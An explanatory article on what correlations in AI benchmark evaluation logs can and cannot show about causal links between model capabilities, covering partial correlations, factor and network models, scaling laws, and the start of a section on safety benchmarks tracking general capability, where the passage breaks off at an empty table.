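# Inferring dependencies between AI capabilities and behaviours from observational evaluation logs

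## What a correlation between two evaluation scores can show

AI developers, and the institutes and academics who check their claims, test models on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually questions with known answers, and a rule for marking the answers. An evaluation log records which model was given which item, what it answered and what score it got. Public collections of these logs now cover thousands of models, and models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others.

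Researchers would like to use correlations between evaluation scores to learn how one property of a model affects another. A developer who knew that following instructions helps a model with mathematics could train instruction following and expect gains in mathematics. A safety team would want to know whether greater capability makes a model more inclined to flatter its users, or whether the two merely occur in the same models. Evaluation logs are convenient for this because the testing has already been done. But nobody assigned the models their properties at random. The models in a log differ in size, many descend from the same pretrained model, some were prepared by their developers for these tests, a single automated grader may have marked both tests, and somebody chose which models to include. Any of these can make two scores correlate even when neither property affects the other.

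### What an evaluation log contains

Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), writes one log for each task it runs. According to UK AISI's documentation page *Log Files*, each log records the model and task, the generation settings, the aggregate results, and every sample with its input, the model's output, the target answer and the score. A tester can give a model the same item several times, since its answers vary from run to run.

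Stacking many such logs gives a table with one row for each combination of model $m$, item $i$ and run $r$, and a score $y_{mir}$ in each row. Averaging the scores over the runs and over all the items of benchmark A gives one number per model, $x_{mA}$, which is the figure shown on leaderboards.

Scores on the same benchmark are not always comparable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public repository for evaluation results, which by May 2026 held records on 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks from 31 reporting formats. It cites LLaMA 65B, for which different evaluators reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge benchmark MMLU. The difference came from the harness, the software that poses the questions and marks the answers. Such details often go unrecorded. In 98% of the repository's rows, the platform that ran the model is missing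 or marked as unknown. Harness differences can affect correlations as well as rankings. If one group of models were tested with a lenient harness and another with a strict one, the harness alone would push several scores up or down together.

A correlation "across models" takes the per-model averages and asks whether models above the mean on A also tend to be above the mean on B:

$$r_{AB}=\frac{\sum_m (x_{mA}-\bar x_A)(x_{mB}-\bar x_B)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (x_{mA}-\bar x_A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (x_{mB}-\bar x_B)^2}}$$

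The sums run over models, so each model counts once, however many items it answered. The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Many studies replace the scores with ranks before applying the formula, which gives Spearman's correlation. For example, *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (2025) rates a benchmark as redundant when its ranking of models agrees, on average, with the rankings from other benchmarks in the same field. Both coefficients describe differences between the models in one collection. They do not describe what happens to a model when someone retrains it, or whether a model's good runs on one test coincide with its good runs on another.

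### The Open LLM Leaderboard v2

Much of the research on these questions uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The model-hosting company Hugging Face ran the leaderboard and opened its second version in June 2024. Updates stopped in 2025, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, and Hugging Face now lists the project as archived. The final table has 4,576 rows.

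Hugging Face put every model through the same harness with the same questions in the same order, which removes the LLaMA problem. The six benchmarks, as Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* describes them, are these:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Obeying explicit instructions about format, such as including a given keyword | Free text, with a strict check of whether the model complied |
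| BBH (Big Bench Hard) | A mixture of difficult tasks: arithmetic, algorithmic reasoning, understanding of language, some world knowledge | Choice among 2 to 19 options |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a collection of high-school mathematics competitions | Free text that must match the right answer exactly, in a set format |
| GPQA | Biology, physics and chemistry questions by specialists, hard for anyone outside the field | Choice among 4 options |
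| MuSR | Reasoning over texts of about 1,000 words: murder mysteries, placing objects, allocating teams | Choice among 2, 3 or 5 options |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many academic and professional subjects | Choice among 10 options |

The leaderboard rescales each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. This changes a model's average and rank, but rescaling a benchmark linearly does not change its correlations with the others.

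*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a positive correlation in all 15 pairs of six scores over the full set of 4,576 models. The rank correlations range from 0.32 for IFEval with MuSR to 0.96 for BBH with MMLU-Pro. Chance is a poor explanation even for the weakest correlation, because with that many independent models the standard error of a correlation near 0.3 is only about 0.01.

The models are not independent, though. Most open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of a few pretrained ones (their base models), and some are merges of several earlier models, so the effective number of separate cases is well below the number of rows. Hugging Face's published table has columns for parameter count, base model and whether a model is a merge, but the "base model" it lists is often itself a fine-tuned version of something else. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models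 via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) used the other columns to trace the ancestry of 3,360 of the 4,576 models. The collection is also not a random sample of any population. According to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the Hugging Face post that launched the second version, users submitted models, other users voted on which to test first, and staff gave priority to a list that they and the community had picked by hand.

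### Defining dependence by intervention

Statisticians usually say that one score depends on another if an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to the second, would change the first. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, apply this idea to a related question, whether a model names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two names often occur together in its training text. The direct test would be to alter the text, retrain the model and compare its answers. They judged that highly impractical for large models, so they estimated the effect from existing data using a causal graph they drew up themselves.

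The standard notation separates observing from setting. $P(B \mid A=a)$ is the distribution of B among models that happen to score $a$ on A. $P(B \mid do(A=a))$ is the distribution of B that would result if someone brought every model to $a$. A capability B depends directly on A if, with all other measured variables $Z$ set to some fixed values $z$, changing A would still change B:

$$P(B \mid do(A=a),\,do(Z=z)) \neq P(B \mid do(A=a'),\,do(Z=z))$$

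In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B stands for such a dependence, and a missing arrow asserts that there is none.

A correlation between two scores across models may not predict how changing a model will affect them. On the leaderboard, IFEval and MATH correlate positively across all models. Yet Hugging Face's staff noticed that the chat version of a base model sometimes scores considerably lower on MATH than the original, apparently because chat training had made it too wordy, while the format of IFEval favours chat models. For those models, the same training probably raised the IFEval score and lowered the MATH score. Chat training is still not a clean intervention on instruction-following, since it changes many things about a model at once. Experiments in this area are hard in large part because it is difficult to change one capability alone.

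### Four graphs behind one correlation

The simplest graph that produces a correlation is A → B, in which A causes B. For example, MATH requires answers in an exact format, so a model that has learned to follow formatting instructions, which IFEval tests, may score higher on MATH for that reason alone. In this case, training A would improve B.

A second variable can also drive both scores, in the graph A ← S → B. Let S be model size. A larger model may retain more facts and so do better on MMLU-Pro, and also handle longer chains of reasoning and so do better on BBH, without either ability contributing to the other. S is then a confounder. If it is the only one, and it is on record, a researcher can remove its influence by comparing models of the same size and averaging over sizes:

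$$P(B \mid do(A=a))=\sum_s P(B \mid A=a, S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

This is the back-door adjustment, which Elazar and colleagues use for their training-data question.

A may instead affect B through a mediator, M (A → M → B). For example, skill at reasoning (A) might help a model work out what an instruction demands, and following the instruction (M) might then earn it marks for a correctly formatted answer (B). A does influence B in this case, but only indirectly, so holding M constant would remove the effect.

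In the remaining case, A → C ← B, the scores can be correlated without any causal link between them or their causes. Two abilities may be unrelated among all models but both affect a third variable C, called a collider, such as whether a model makes it onto a curated list. Suppose half of all models pass test A and half pass test B, independently, and the curator drops those that fail both. Among the models left, any that failed A must have passed B, and the correlation between the two results falls from 0 to −0.5. A rule that favoured evenly balanced models would instead create a positive correlation. The leaderboard contains an example, a correlation whose sign differs between the whole table and a curated part of it.

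### Removing a third variable: partial correlation

When size is on record for each model, a researcher can ask how far A and B still go together once size has explained what it can. The procedure is to predict A from S with a straight line, predict B from S in the same way, and correlate the two sets of errors. The result is the partial correlation, and it follows from the three ordinary correlations:

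$$r_{AB\cdot S}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}$$

Take a population of models in which size is the only link between two scores. With all variables in units of their standard deviation, let

$$A=0.9\,S+e_A,\qquad B=0.8\,S+e_B$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are unrelated to each other and to size. A then correlates 0.9 with size and B 0.8, and the correlation between A and B is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Many readers would take 0.72 as good evidence that the two abilities belong together, though neither has any effect on the other. The partial correlation exposes this, since the numerator is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0.

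The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in $r_{AB}$ because the formula divides the difference between $r_{AB}$ and 0.72 by $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.36}$, or about 0.26. An observed correlation of 0.80 gives a partial correlation of 0.31. An observed correlation of 0.60, though still strongly positive, gives −0.46, which means that among models of equal size, those better at A would tend to be worse at B. When both scores correlate this strongly with size, a modest error in any of the three correlations can change the conclusion.

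A chain can produce the same figures as a common cause. If A raises M with a coefficient of 0.9 and M raises B with a coefficient of 0.8, again in standard deviations, the three correlations are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.72, and the partial correlation of A and B given M is still zero. No one could tell from these figures alone which of the two graphs had produced them, however many models were evaluated. But training that raises A by one standard deviation would raise B by 0.72 standard deviations in the chain, and would not change B under the common cause.

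Outside knowledge sometimes resolves this ambiguity. Developers fix a model's parameter count before anyone tests it, so a benchmark score cannot cause the model's size, which rules out the chain reading. When the third variable is another benchmark score, there is no such time order to use, so the ambiguity is greatest in the cases where researchers most want an answer.

Controlling for a collider, a common effect of two variables, can create a correlation between variables that are unrelated. If A and B are uncorrelated but each correlates 0.6 with a common effect C, the formula gives a partial correlation of −0.36/0.64, or −0.56. The same problem arises on a leaderboard when the control is the model's average over all its benchmarks, a tempting measure of general quality, because the average is calculated from the scores being compared. With six unrelated benchmarks of equal variance,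 holding the average fixed gives every pair a partial correlation of −0.2.

### Many scores at once

For a larger set of scores, one can compute the partial correlation of each pair given all the rest. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, set out the method for psychological tests, where the same questions about correlated scores came up long before language models. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the scores and $K=\Sigma^{-1}$ its inverse, the precision matrix, with entries $\kappa_{jk}$. The partial correlation of scores $j$ and $k$ given all the others is

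$$-\frac{\kappa_{jk}}{\sqrt{\kappa_{jj}\,\kappa_{kk}}}$$

For the size example, with the variables in the order A, B, S, the two matrices are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.72&0.9\\0.72&1&0.8\\0.9&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K\approx\begin{pmatrix}5.26&0&-4.74\\0&2.78&-2.22\\-4.74&-2.22&7.04\end{pmatrix}$$

Every entry of $\Sigma$ is large, but the entry of $K$ for A and B is zero, so they have no linear association after controlling for S. The Gaussian graphical model has one node for each variable and an edge between two nodes wherever their entry in $K$ is not zero. Here the graph is A — S — B, with undirected edges. The six leaderboard scores would give a graph with up to 15 edges.

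Reading each edge as a direct dependence requires strong assumptions. All common causes of the scores must be in the graph and measured well, because poor measurement leaves some of the confounding in place. Epskamp and colleagues call the absence of unobserved causes a critical assumption of the model. They add that if a latent factor (an unobserved variable assumed to produce the correlations) is present, one should in general expect no missing edges. For example, suppose a single latent factor drives six benchmarks, each correlating 0.8 with it, and no benchmark affects another. Every pair then correlates 0.64 and has a partial correlation of 0.18 after controlling for the other four, so the graph has all 15 possible edges.

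Two uncorrelated scores also acquire an edge between them if they share an effect (a collider) elsewhere in the graph, as Epskamp and colleagues note. Selecting the models on a common effect can do the same, even though the selection does not appear in the graph. A zero in $K$ means full independence given the other variables only if the scores follow a joint normal distribution; otherwise it excludes only a linear relation. Normality looks doubtful for GPQA and MuSR, since Hugging Face reported at the leaderboard's launch that most models scored close to random guessing on GPQA and few did better than that on MuSR. The method also treats the models as independent draws from one population in which the same relations hold throughout, which is hard to believe when models share base models. Finally, reading a missing edge as the absence of a dependence requires assuming that two influences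 of opposite sign have not cancelled out.

### Why several causal graphs fit the same data

Even if all those assumptions hold, the edges still lack a direction. The pattern A — S — B, with no edge between A and B, could come from the common cause A ← S → B, the chain A → S → B or the reverse chain B → S → A. All three can produce exactly the same covariance matrix, so evaluating more models of the same sort would not help to choose between them. The collider A → S ← B can be distinguished from these three because its A and B are uncorrelated until one controls for S.

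The choice of graphs widens as edges are added. If every pair of scores is joined, a researcher can put the six benchmarks in any of 720 orders, regress each score on those before it, and obtain a linear causal model that reproduces the covariance matrix perfectly. Depending on the order, mathematics could be a cause of every other ability or an effect of them all. A good fit is therefore very weak evidence for any particular graph.

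A causal quantity is identified, in the statistical sense, when the data and the stated assumptions together leave only one possible value for it. Covariances among scores cannot identify it without something more, such as an experiment, a known order in time or a restriction on how the variables can behave. Jin and colleagues add a comparison between groups of models. They assume that models fine-tuned from different base models share one causal graph but differ in the strengths of its arrows, and they use those differences to narrow down the possible graphs. How reliable the resulting arrows are depends on that assumption.

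### Principal components

Many studies of evaluation logs begin by compressing the scores, and the usual tool is principal component analysis. The first principal component is a weighted sum of the scores,

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_6x_6,\qquad w_1^2+\dots+w_6^2=1$$

with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible from model to model. The second component maximises the remaining variation under the condition that it be uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as scores. On the leaderboard, Jin and colleagues found that the first component accounts for 76% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 6%.

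A principal component summarises correlations and does not show what caused them. For two standardised scores with a positive correlation $r$, the first component is proportional to their sum and its share of the variance is $(1+r)/2$. The correlation of 0.72 therefore gives a share of 86%, whether it comes from the common cause or the chain. A dominant first component does not establish that a latent factor, or "general ability", lies behind all the scores, though people often treat it as the discovery of one. For human test scores, Epskamp and colleagues cite an alternative explanation, a 2006 model by van der Maas and others in which separate cognitive abilities strengthen one another as they develop, so that all the scores become positively correlated without a general factor.

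## Why almost all benchmark scores rise together

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, as the reason. Language models show the same pattern more strongly. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that correlations between human cognitive tests average about 0.45 to 0.50. In the collections of benchmark scores that researchers have analysed since 2023, typical correlations range from 0.56 to 0.82.

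To predict whether training a model on code would improve its mathematics, a developer needs to know why benchmark scores rise together. All the scores might depend on a single general ability or on model size, or the capabilities might improve one another, and these explanations imply different effects of the training. Most researchers have started with factor analysis, which looks for a few latent factors that could account for all the correlations. Each benchmark has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly its score varies with that factor.

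### The early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language model tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A procedure that balances fit against simplicity favoured three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). These accounted for 82% of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are not a single thing.

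The evidence for that conclusion was limited. Two standard measures of fit, the CFI and the RMSEA, were 0.70 and 0.26. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) lists the conventional cut-offs for an acceptable model as a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit. A Bayesian analysis they ran as a check sorted most tasks into the same three groups, but it used the same 29 models, 21 of which came from just three companies, often as several sizes of one product.

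They also correlated each factor with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. Putting their figures into the formula for a partial correlation shows how far the three factors would still go together among models of equal size:

| Pair of factors | Correlation | Partial correlation given log size |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Comprehension and language modelling | 0.43 | 0.14 |
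| Language modelling and reasoning | 0.22 | −0.04 |

With 29 models, the standard error of each adjusted figure is about 0.2, so none of them differs reliably from zero. Size could explain most of the association between the factors. But instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions) tended to be higher on the reasoning factor (correlation 0.44) and lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), and a difference in one general ability would not raise one factor while lowering the other.

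The published version of Ilić and Gignac's study uses a much larger sample, with scores on 12 tests for 3,862 models, downloaded from Hugging Face in March 2024. Many of these models were near copies. Ilić and Gignac removed the most redundant ones and those no longer on the site, leaving 2,415. They then dropped any model whose name and parameter count were too close to another's, leaving 591. They found a general factor and a smaller one for tests of knowledge and reading. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the general factor's share of the variance as about 66%. The results were very similar with 591 and with 2,415 models, so near copies do not seem to have produced them. But filtering by name would not catch two models with unrelated names and the same base model.

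### Larger shares and smaller samples

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis on 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks, using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same construct, but their own experiments suggest that this depends on which tests are included. When they gave ten models a visual pattern puzzle adapted from a human test of abstract reasoning, the scores correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With only ten models, however, that result would be compatible with a true correlation of 0.6.

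The research organisation Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs drawn from 17 benchmarks, though its description of the method gives the number as 15. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The description of the method swaps these two figures, probably by mistake.) Epoch required each pair to have at least five models in common, but with only five, even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

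Epoch also points out that the correlations depend heavily on release dates. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank those two models the same way, so two benchmarks that both cover such a range will correlate highly. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only a year or so of releases.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the cells are empty, and his main analysis uses the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. He then fitted a linear time trend to each benchmark, subtracted it, and repeated the analysis. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark, and the first component accounted for 77% of the variance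 that remained. Time therefore explains part of the general factor, but most of the factor remains after the trend is removed. Model size is another common cause. Developers often release a large and a small model together, and removing the time trend does not adjust for the difference in size between them.

Krakauer states in his abstract that all 28 correlations between pairs of benchmarks are positive. Eight benchmarks do form 28 pairs (8 × 7 / 2), but elsewhere in the paper he attributes the 28 pairs to a set of six benchmarks, which has only 15, as he correctly states in one caption. The correlations are all positive in both sets, but the weakest is 0.42 among the eight benchmarks and only 0.04 among the six. That 0.04 is between MMLU-Pro and the coding benchmark HumanEval, whose scores are practically unrelated.

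The rise and fall of the title comes from splitting the models into four periods and analysing four of the benchmarks within each:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising their models. He calls the last row descriptive because four models are too few for a test.

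Correlations between benchmarks would also fall if the models' abilities covered a narrower range. Suppose a general factor contributes 0.8 to the variance of every score and each benchmark adds 0.2 of its own, so that any two scores correlate at 0.8. In a group of models with half the variance in general ability, the factor contributes 0.4 and the correlation drops to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, even though the models' structure has not changed. Krakauer's average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the middle periods, which left models less room to differ.

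The percentages from different studies are hard to compare directly. Haznitrama and colleagues counted only variance that the benchmarks share. A principal component also absorbs some of the variance peculiar to each benchmark, and it absorbs more when there are few of them. If $K$ benchmarks all correlate $r$ with one another, the first component's share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

so five benchmarks that all correlate 0.75 would give 80%, where a factor analysis would give 75%.

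### The factor model

Unlike a principal component, which is only a sum of scores, a factor is an assumed cause of them. Epskamp and colleagues write the model as

$$\mathbf y=\Lambda\boldsymbol\eta+\boldsymbol\varepsilon,\qquad \Sigma=\Lambda\Psi\Lambda^{\top}+\Theta$$

Here $\mathbf y$ holds a model's scores minus their means, $\boldsymbol\eta$ holds its values on the factors, and $\Lambda$ holds the loadings. The residuals $\boldsymbol\varepsilon$ are the parts of the scores specific to each benchmark. $\Psi$ is the covariance matrix of the factors, and $\Theta$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals. Some researchers replace $\Psi$ with causal arrows from one factor to another.

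The usual assumption is that $\Theta$ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. This is called local independence. Once the factors are fixed, the scores are independent:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_p\mid\boldsymbol\eta)=\prod_{j=1}^{p}P(y_j\mid\boldsymbol\eta)$$

Under this assumption no benchmark score, and no skill peculiar to one benchmark, affects another. With one factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two benchmarks is simply the product of their loadings, $r_{jk}=\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Four benchmarks then have six correlations that depend on only four loadings, and the correlations must satisfy

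$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

Data can violate these equations, so the one-factor model can be refuted. If the equations hold, the factor could still be general ability, model size, training data quality or preparation for the tests. Such preparation can also change how many factors there appear to be.

Local independence often looks doubtful. Epskamp and colleagues give the example of a health questionnaire that asks whether people can walk a few hundred metres and whether they can walk more than a kilometre. Anyone who can walk the longer distance can walk the shorter one, whatever their general health. Benchmarks have similar overlaps. A model that cannot do the arithmetic in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, will probably also fail competition problems that require the same arithmetic.

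### Capabilities that strengthen one another

In the rival explanation, which van der Maas and others proposed for human abilities, each ability helps the others develop, and there is no general factor. In a language model, this mutual help would have to happen during training. For example, a model that has learned to read complicated sentences might learn more from a mathematics textbook, and practice at mathematics might in turn help it follow complicated arguments.

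A simple linear version is enough to show why correlations cannot distinguish this account from a general factor. Let six capabilities each receive a contribution from the other five, plus an independent input $\zeta_j$ of their own, such as the amount of relevant training data:

$$x_j=b\sum_{k\neq j}x_k+\zeta_j$$

If the six inputs have equal variance, every pair of capabilities has the same correlation $r$. Solving the equations shows that the feedback multiplies the sum of the six inputs by $1/(1-5b)$ and the differences between them by $1/(1+b)$, from which it follows that

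$$\frac{1+5r}{1-r}=\left(\frac{1+b}{1-5b}\right)^2$$

With $b=0.134$, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.64, the same as when a single factor has a loading of 0.8 on each of six benchmarks. Both accounts give the same correlation matrix, so the scores cannot show which is correct.

If training raises one capability by one standard deviation without changing the general factor, the factor model predicts no change in the other five, while the network model predicts that each of them rises by $b/(1-4b)$, or 0.29 standard deviations.

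A third explanation yields the same matrix. Krakauer mentions the psychologist Godfrey Thomson's 1916 idea that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of elementary processes. If each benchmark drew at random on 64% of a large number of independent skills, two benchmarks would again correlate about 0.64, even though there would be no general ability and no skill would affect another.

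### Looking for links that the factors leave over

A general factor and direct links between capabilities could also both exist. Epskamp and colleagues propose residual network modelling for this case. The method keeps the factors but drops local independence, and replaces the residual covariance matrix with a network:

$$\Sigma=\Lambda\Psi\Lambda^{\top}+\Delta(I-\Omega)^{-1}\Delta$$

$\Omega$ contains the partial correlation between each pair of residuals, given the other residuals, and $\Delta$ is a diagonal matrix that sets their scale. The search starts with no links. At each step it tries every possible change and keeps the one that improves the fit most. It stops when no change improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Suppose, for example, that six benchmarks each have a loading of 0.8 on one factor, but that two of them correlate 0.75 where the factor implies 0.64.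 The residuals of those two then have a correlation of (0.75 − 0.64)/0.36, or about 0.31, which is the kind of dependence the search is meant to find.

Epskamp and colleagues tested the search on simulated data with two factors and ten variables. It rarely added false links at any sample size, and it reliably found the true ones with more than about 250 independent cases. Of the studies above, only Ilić and Gignac's has that many models, and they are not all independent. The number of benchmarks also limits how many links can be estimated. Six benchmarks have 15 correlations, and a single factor has six loadings to estimate, which leaves room for at most nine links.

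A leftover link also doesn't show a direct dependence. The two benchmarks may share questions, a format or a grader, or the researcher may have left out a factor. Federiakin fitted factor models to both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, allowing pairs of residuals to correlate when the model fitted poorly without it, and says that interpreting these correlations requires a careful look at what the benchmarks contain. Epskamp and colleagues object to adding such correlations one at a time because readers then can't easily tell how the researcher arrived at the final model. A systematic search avoids that problem, but the researcher still has to interpret the links it finds.

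Krakauer used a simpler method to look for structure beyond the general factor. He subtracted the first principal component from the five benchmarks and found that the ten remaining correlations had a mean of −0.24, with seven of them negative. He interprets the negative values as trade-offs, in which improving one capability worsens another. But subtracting the component forces a weighted sum of the remainders to be zero, so if some are above average, others must be below. With five benchmarks of equal weight and equal remaining variance, the mean correlation must be −1/4 even if no trade-off exists. His weights were nearly equal, and his mean correlation was almost exactly −1/4.

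The pattern around that average may still reflect two smaller factors, since competition mathematics and the science benchmark GPQA kept a correlation of 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding kept one of 0.53. Krakauer's test did not support any further factors, but it could not have done so. The five components add up to 5, and the first took 4.50, which left about 0.5 for the other four together. The second needed more than 1.48 to count.

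### Adding compute and model size

Developers already know one cause of good scores, which is the amount of computation they spend on training. Scaling laws describe how performance improves with compute, but each law normally covers one family, a set of models of different sizes trained in the same way. Some families get more out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, connect the families through a small set of shared capabilities. For model $m$ in family $f$, trained with compute $C_m$, they assume

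$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f$$

$$B_{i,m}\approx\gamma_i^{\top}S_m$$

$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m)\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha$$

$S_m$ is a short list of model $m$'s capabilities, $B_{i,m}$ is the model's error on standard benchmark $i$, and $E_m$ is the error to be predicted on some harder task. The function $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse of the logistic function, makes the predicted error follow an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Only the first equation depends on the model's family, so two models with the same $S$ should do equally well on every benchmark, even if they come from different families. In that equation, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently a family turns compute into capabilities. If two families both gain one unit of a capability for every tenfold increase in compute, but one starts 0.3 units higher, that family needs only half as much compute to reach any given level,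 since $10^{0.3}$ is about 2.

Ruan and colleagues estimated $S$ by taking the first three principal components of scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose nearly linearly with log compute, with $R^2$ above 0.9.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, criticises both this approach and factor analysis. Factor models leave out model size, so in his view the general factor they find is often just a stand-in for it. Ruan and colleagues compute capabilities directly from the scores, so mislabelled answers and leaked test questions count as capability. Kearns's structured capabilities model puts size before the capabilities and measurement error after them. Reduced to a linear form,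 the idea is

$$S_m=\theta\log N_m+\nu+\zeta_m,\qquad \mathbf y_m=\Lambda S_m+\boldsymbol\varepsilon_m$$

where $N_m$ is the parameter count, $\zeta_m$ is the part of a model's capabilities that its size does not explain, and $\boldsymbol\varepsilon_m$ is measurement error. Kearns fitted his model to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It did better than an ordinary factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared.

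This supports the suspicion that much of the general factor in those data is size, though that would be too strong a claim for every collection. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, the factors' correlations with log size ranged from 0.49 to 0.70, so size explained at most about half of the variance in any factor. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general ability, with diminishing returns, and concluded that other characteristics must matter too. Parameter count is also a narrower measure than compute. Training a model of fixed size on more or better text may raise all its scores together, and in Kearns's model that gain would appear in $\zeta_m$ as if it were a separate capability.

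### Whether good prediction is evidence of causal structure

The factor analyses mostly report how well a statistical model fits scores that the researchers already have. Ruan and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they fitted their equations to 47 weaker language models, none trained with more compute than Llama-2 7B, and then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They used tasks that other researchers had called emergent because models seemed to become able to do them suddenly at a certain scale. The predictions were close to the actual scores and had much lower error than predictions from compute. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the cut-off for the weaker group because too many of its models already had near-perfect scores.

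They also published their fitted equations in May 2024 and later checked them against 20 models released by September, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were again accurate, which is good evidence against overfitting. Their prediction of performance on agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps, is less well tested, because the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. Kearns held out whole benchmark tasks and reports that his capability estimates predicted performance on them more accurately than estimates from an observational scaling law did.

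Predictions of this kind can be accurate even if the causal arrows are wrong. In the example of six capabilities that all correlate 0.64, the best linear prediction of the sixth from the other five explains 58% of its variance. This is true whether a general factor or a network produced the correlations, because the best linear prediction depends only on the correlations themselves. The two explanations differ, however, on whether training one capability would improve the others.

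The comparison with compute also shows, with real data, that how well a variable predicts is a poor guide to whether it is a cause. Compute is a cause of benchmark scores, while one benchmark score probably has little effect on another. Yet other benchmark scores predicted the held-out results much better than compute did, because they also reflect how well each family used its compute.

Ruan and colleagues also interpret the weights in their equations causally. The coding benchmark HumanEval had a large weight in predicting agent performance, and they describe programming capability as "driving" that performance. But models that are good at coding may also have had more compute, better data or more training for multi-step tasks. The claim that compute increases capability is better supported. Developers choose the compute before training and keep the recipe much the same within a family,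 so comparing the sizes in one family comes fairly close to an experiment. The data contain no similar comparison between models that differ mainly in programming capability.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) proposes setting the causal question aside. He would define a capability such as reasoning by its expected relations to other capabilities and tasks, and test a benchmark by whether its scores show those relations. On that view, successful prediction supports using a capability concept but doesn't show that anything inside the model corresponds to it. He also argues that a model's behaviour on one kind of task does not cause its behaviour on another. This is true of the answers themselves, since a model's reply to a coding question does not change its reply to a planning question. But training a model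 to code might still change how it plans, and testing that would require training otherwise identical models on different amounts of code.

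## Safety scores and general capability

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which test properties such as truthfulness, fairness and resistance to misuse. If these scores rise with general capability, as most benchmark scores do, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated which safety benchmarks make this possible.

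### The 2024 correlations

The researchers standardised scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and BBH, to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the models. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component of these standardised scores. They reversed any safety measure on which a high value was bad, for instance by counting failed attacks instead of successful ones. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between each safety score and the capability score. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

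The sample had 27 base models and 26 chat models, analysed separately. All were open-weight models available by mid-2024, such as Llama 3, Mixtral and Falcon, and eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen1.5. The first component accounted for 78% of the variance in capability scores among the base models and 71% among the chat models. These are the main results for chat models:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
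|---|---|---|
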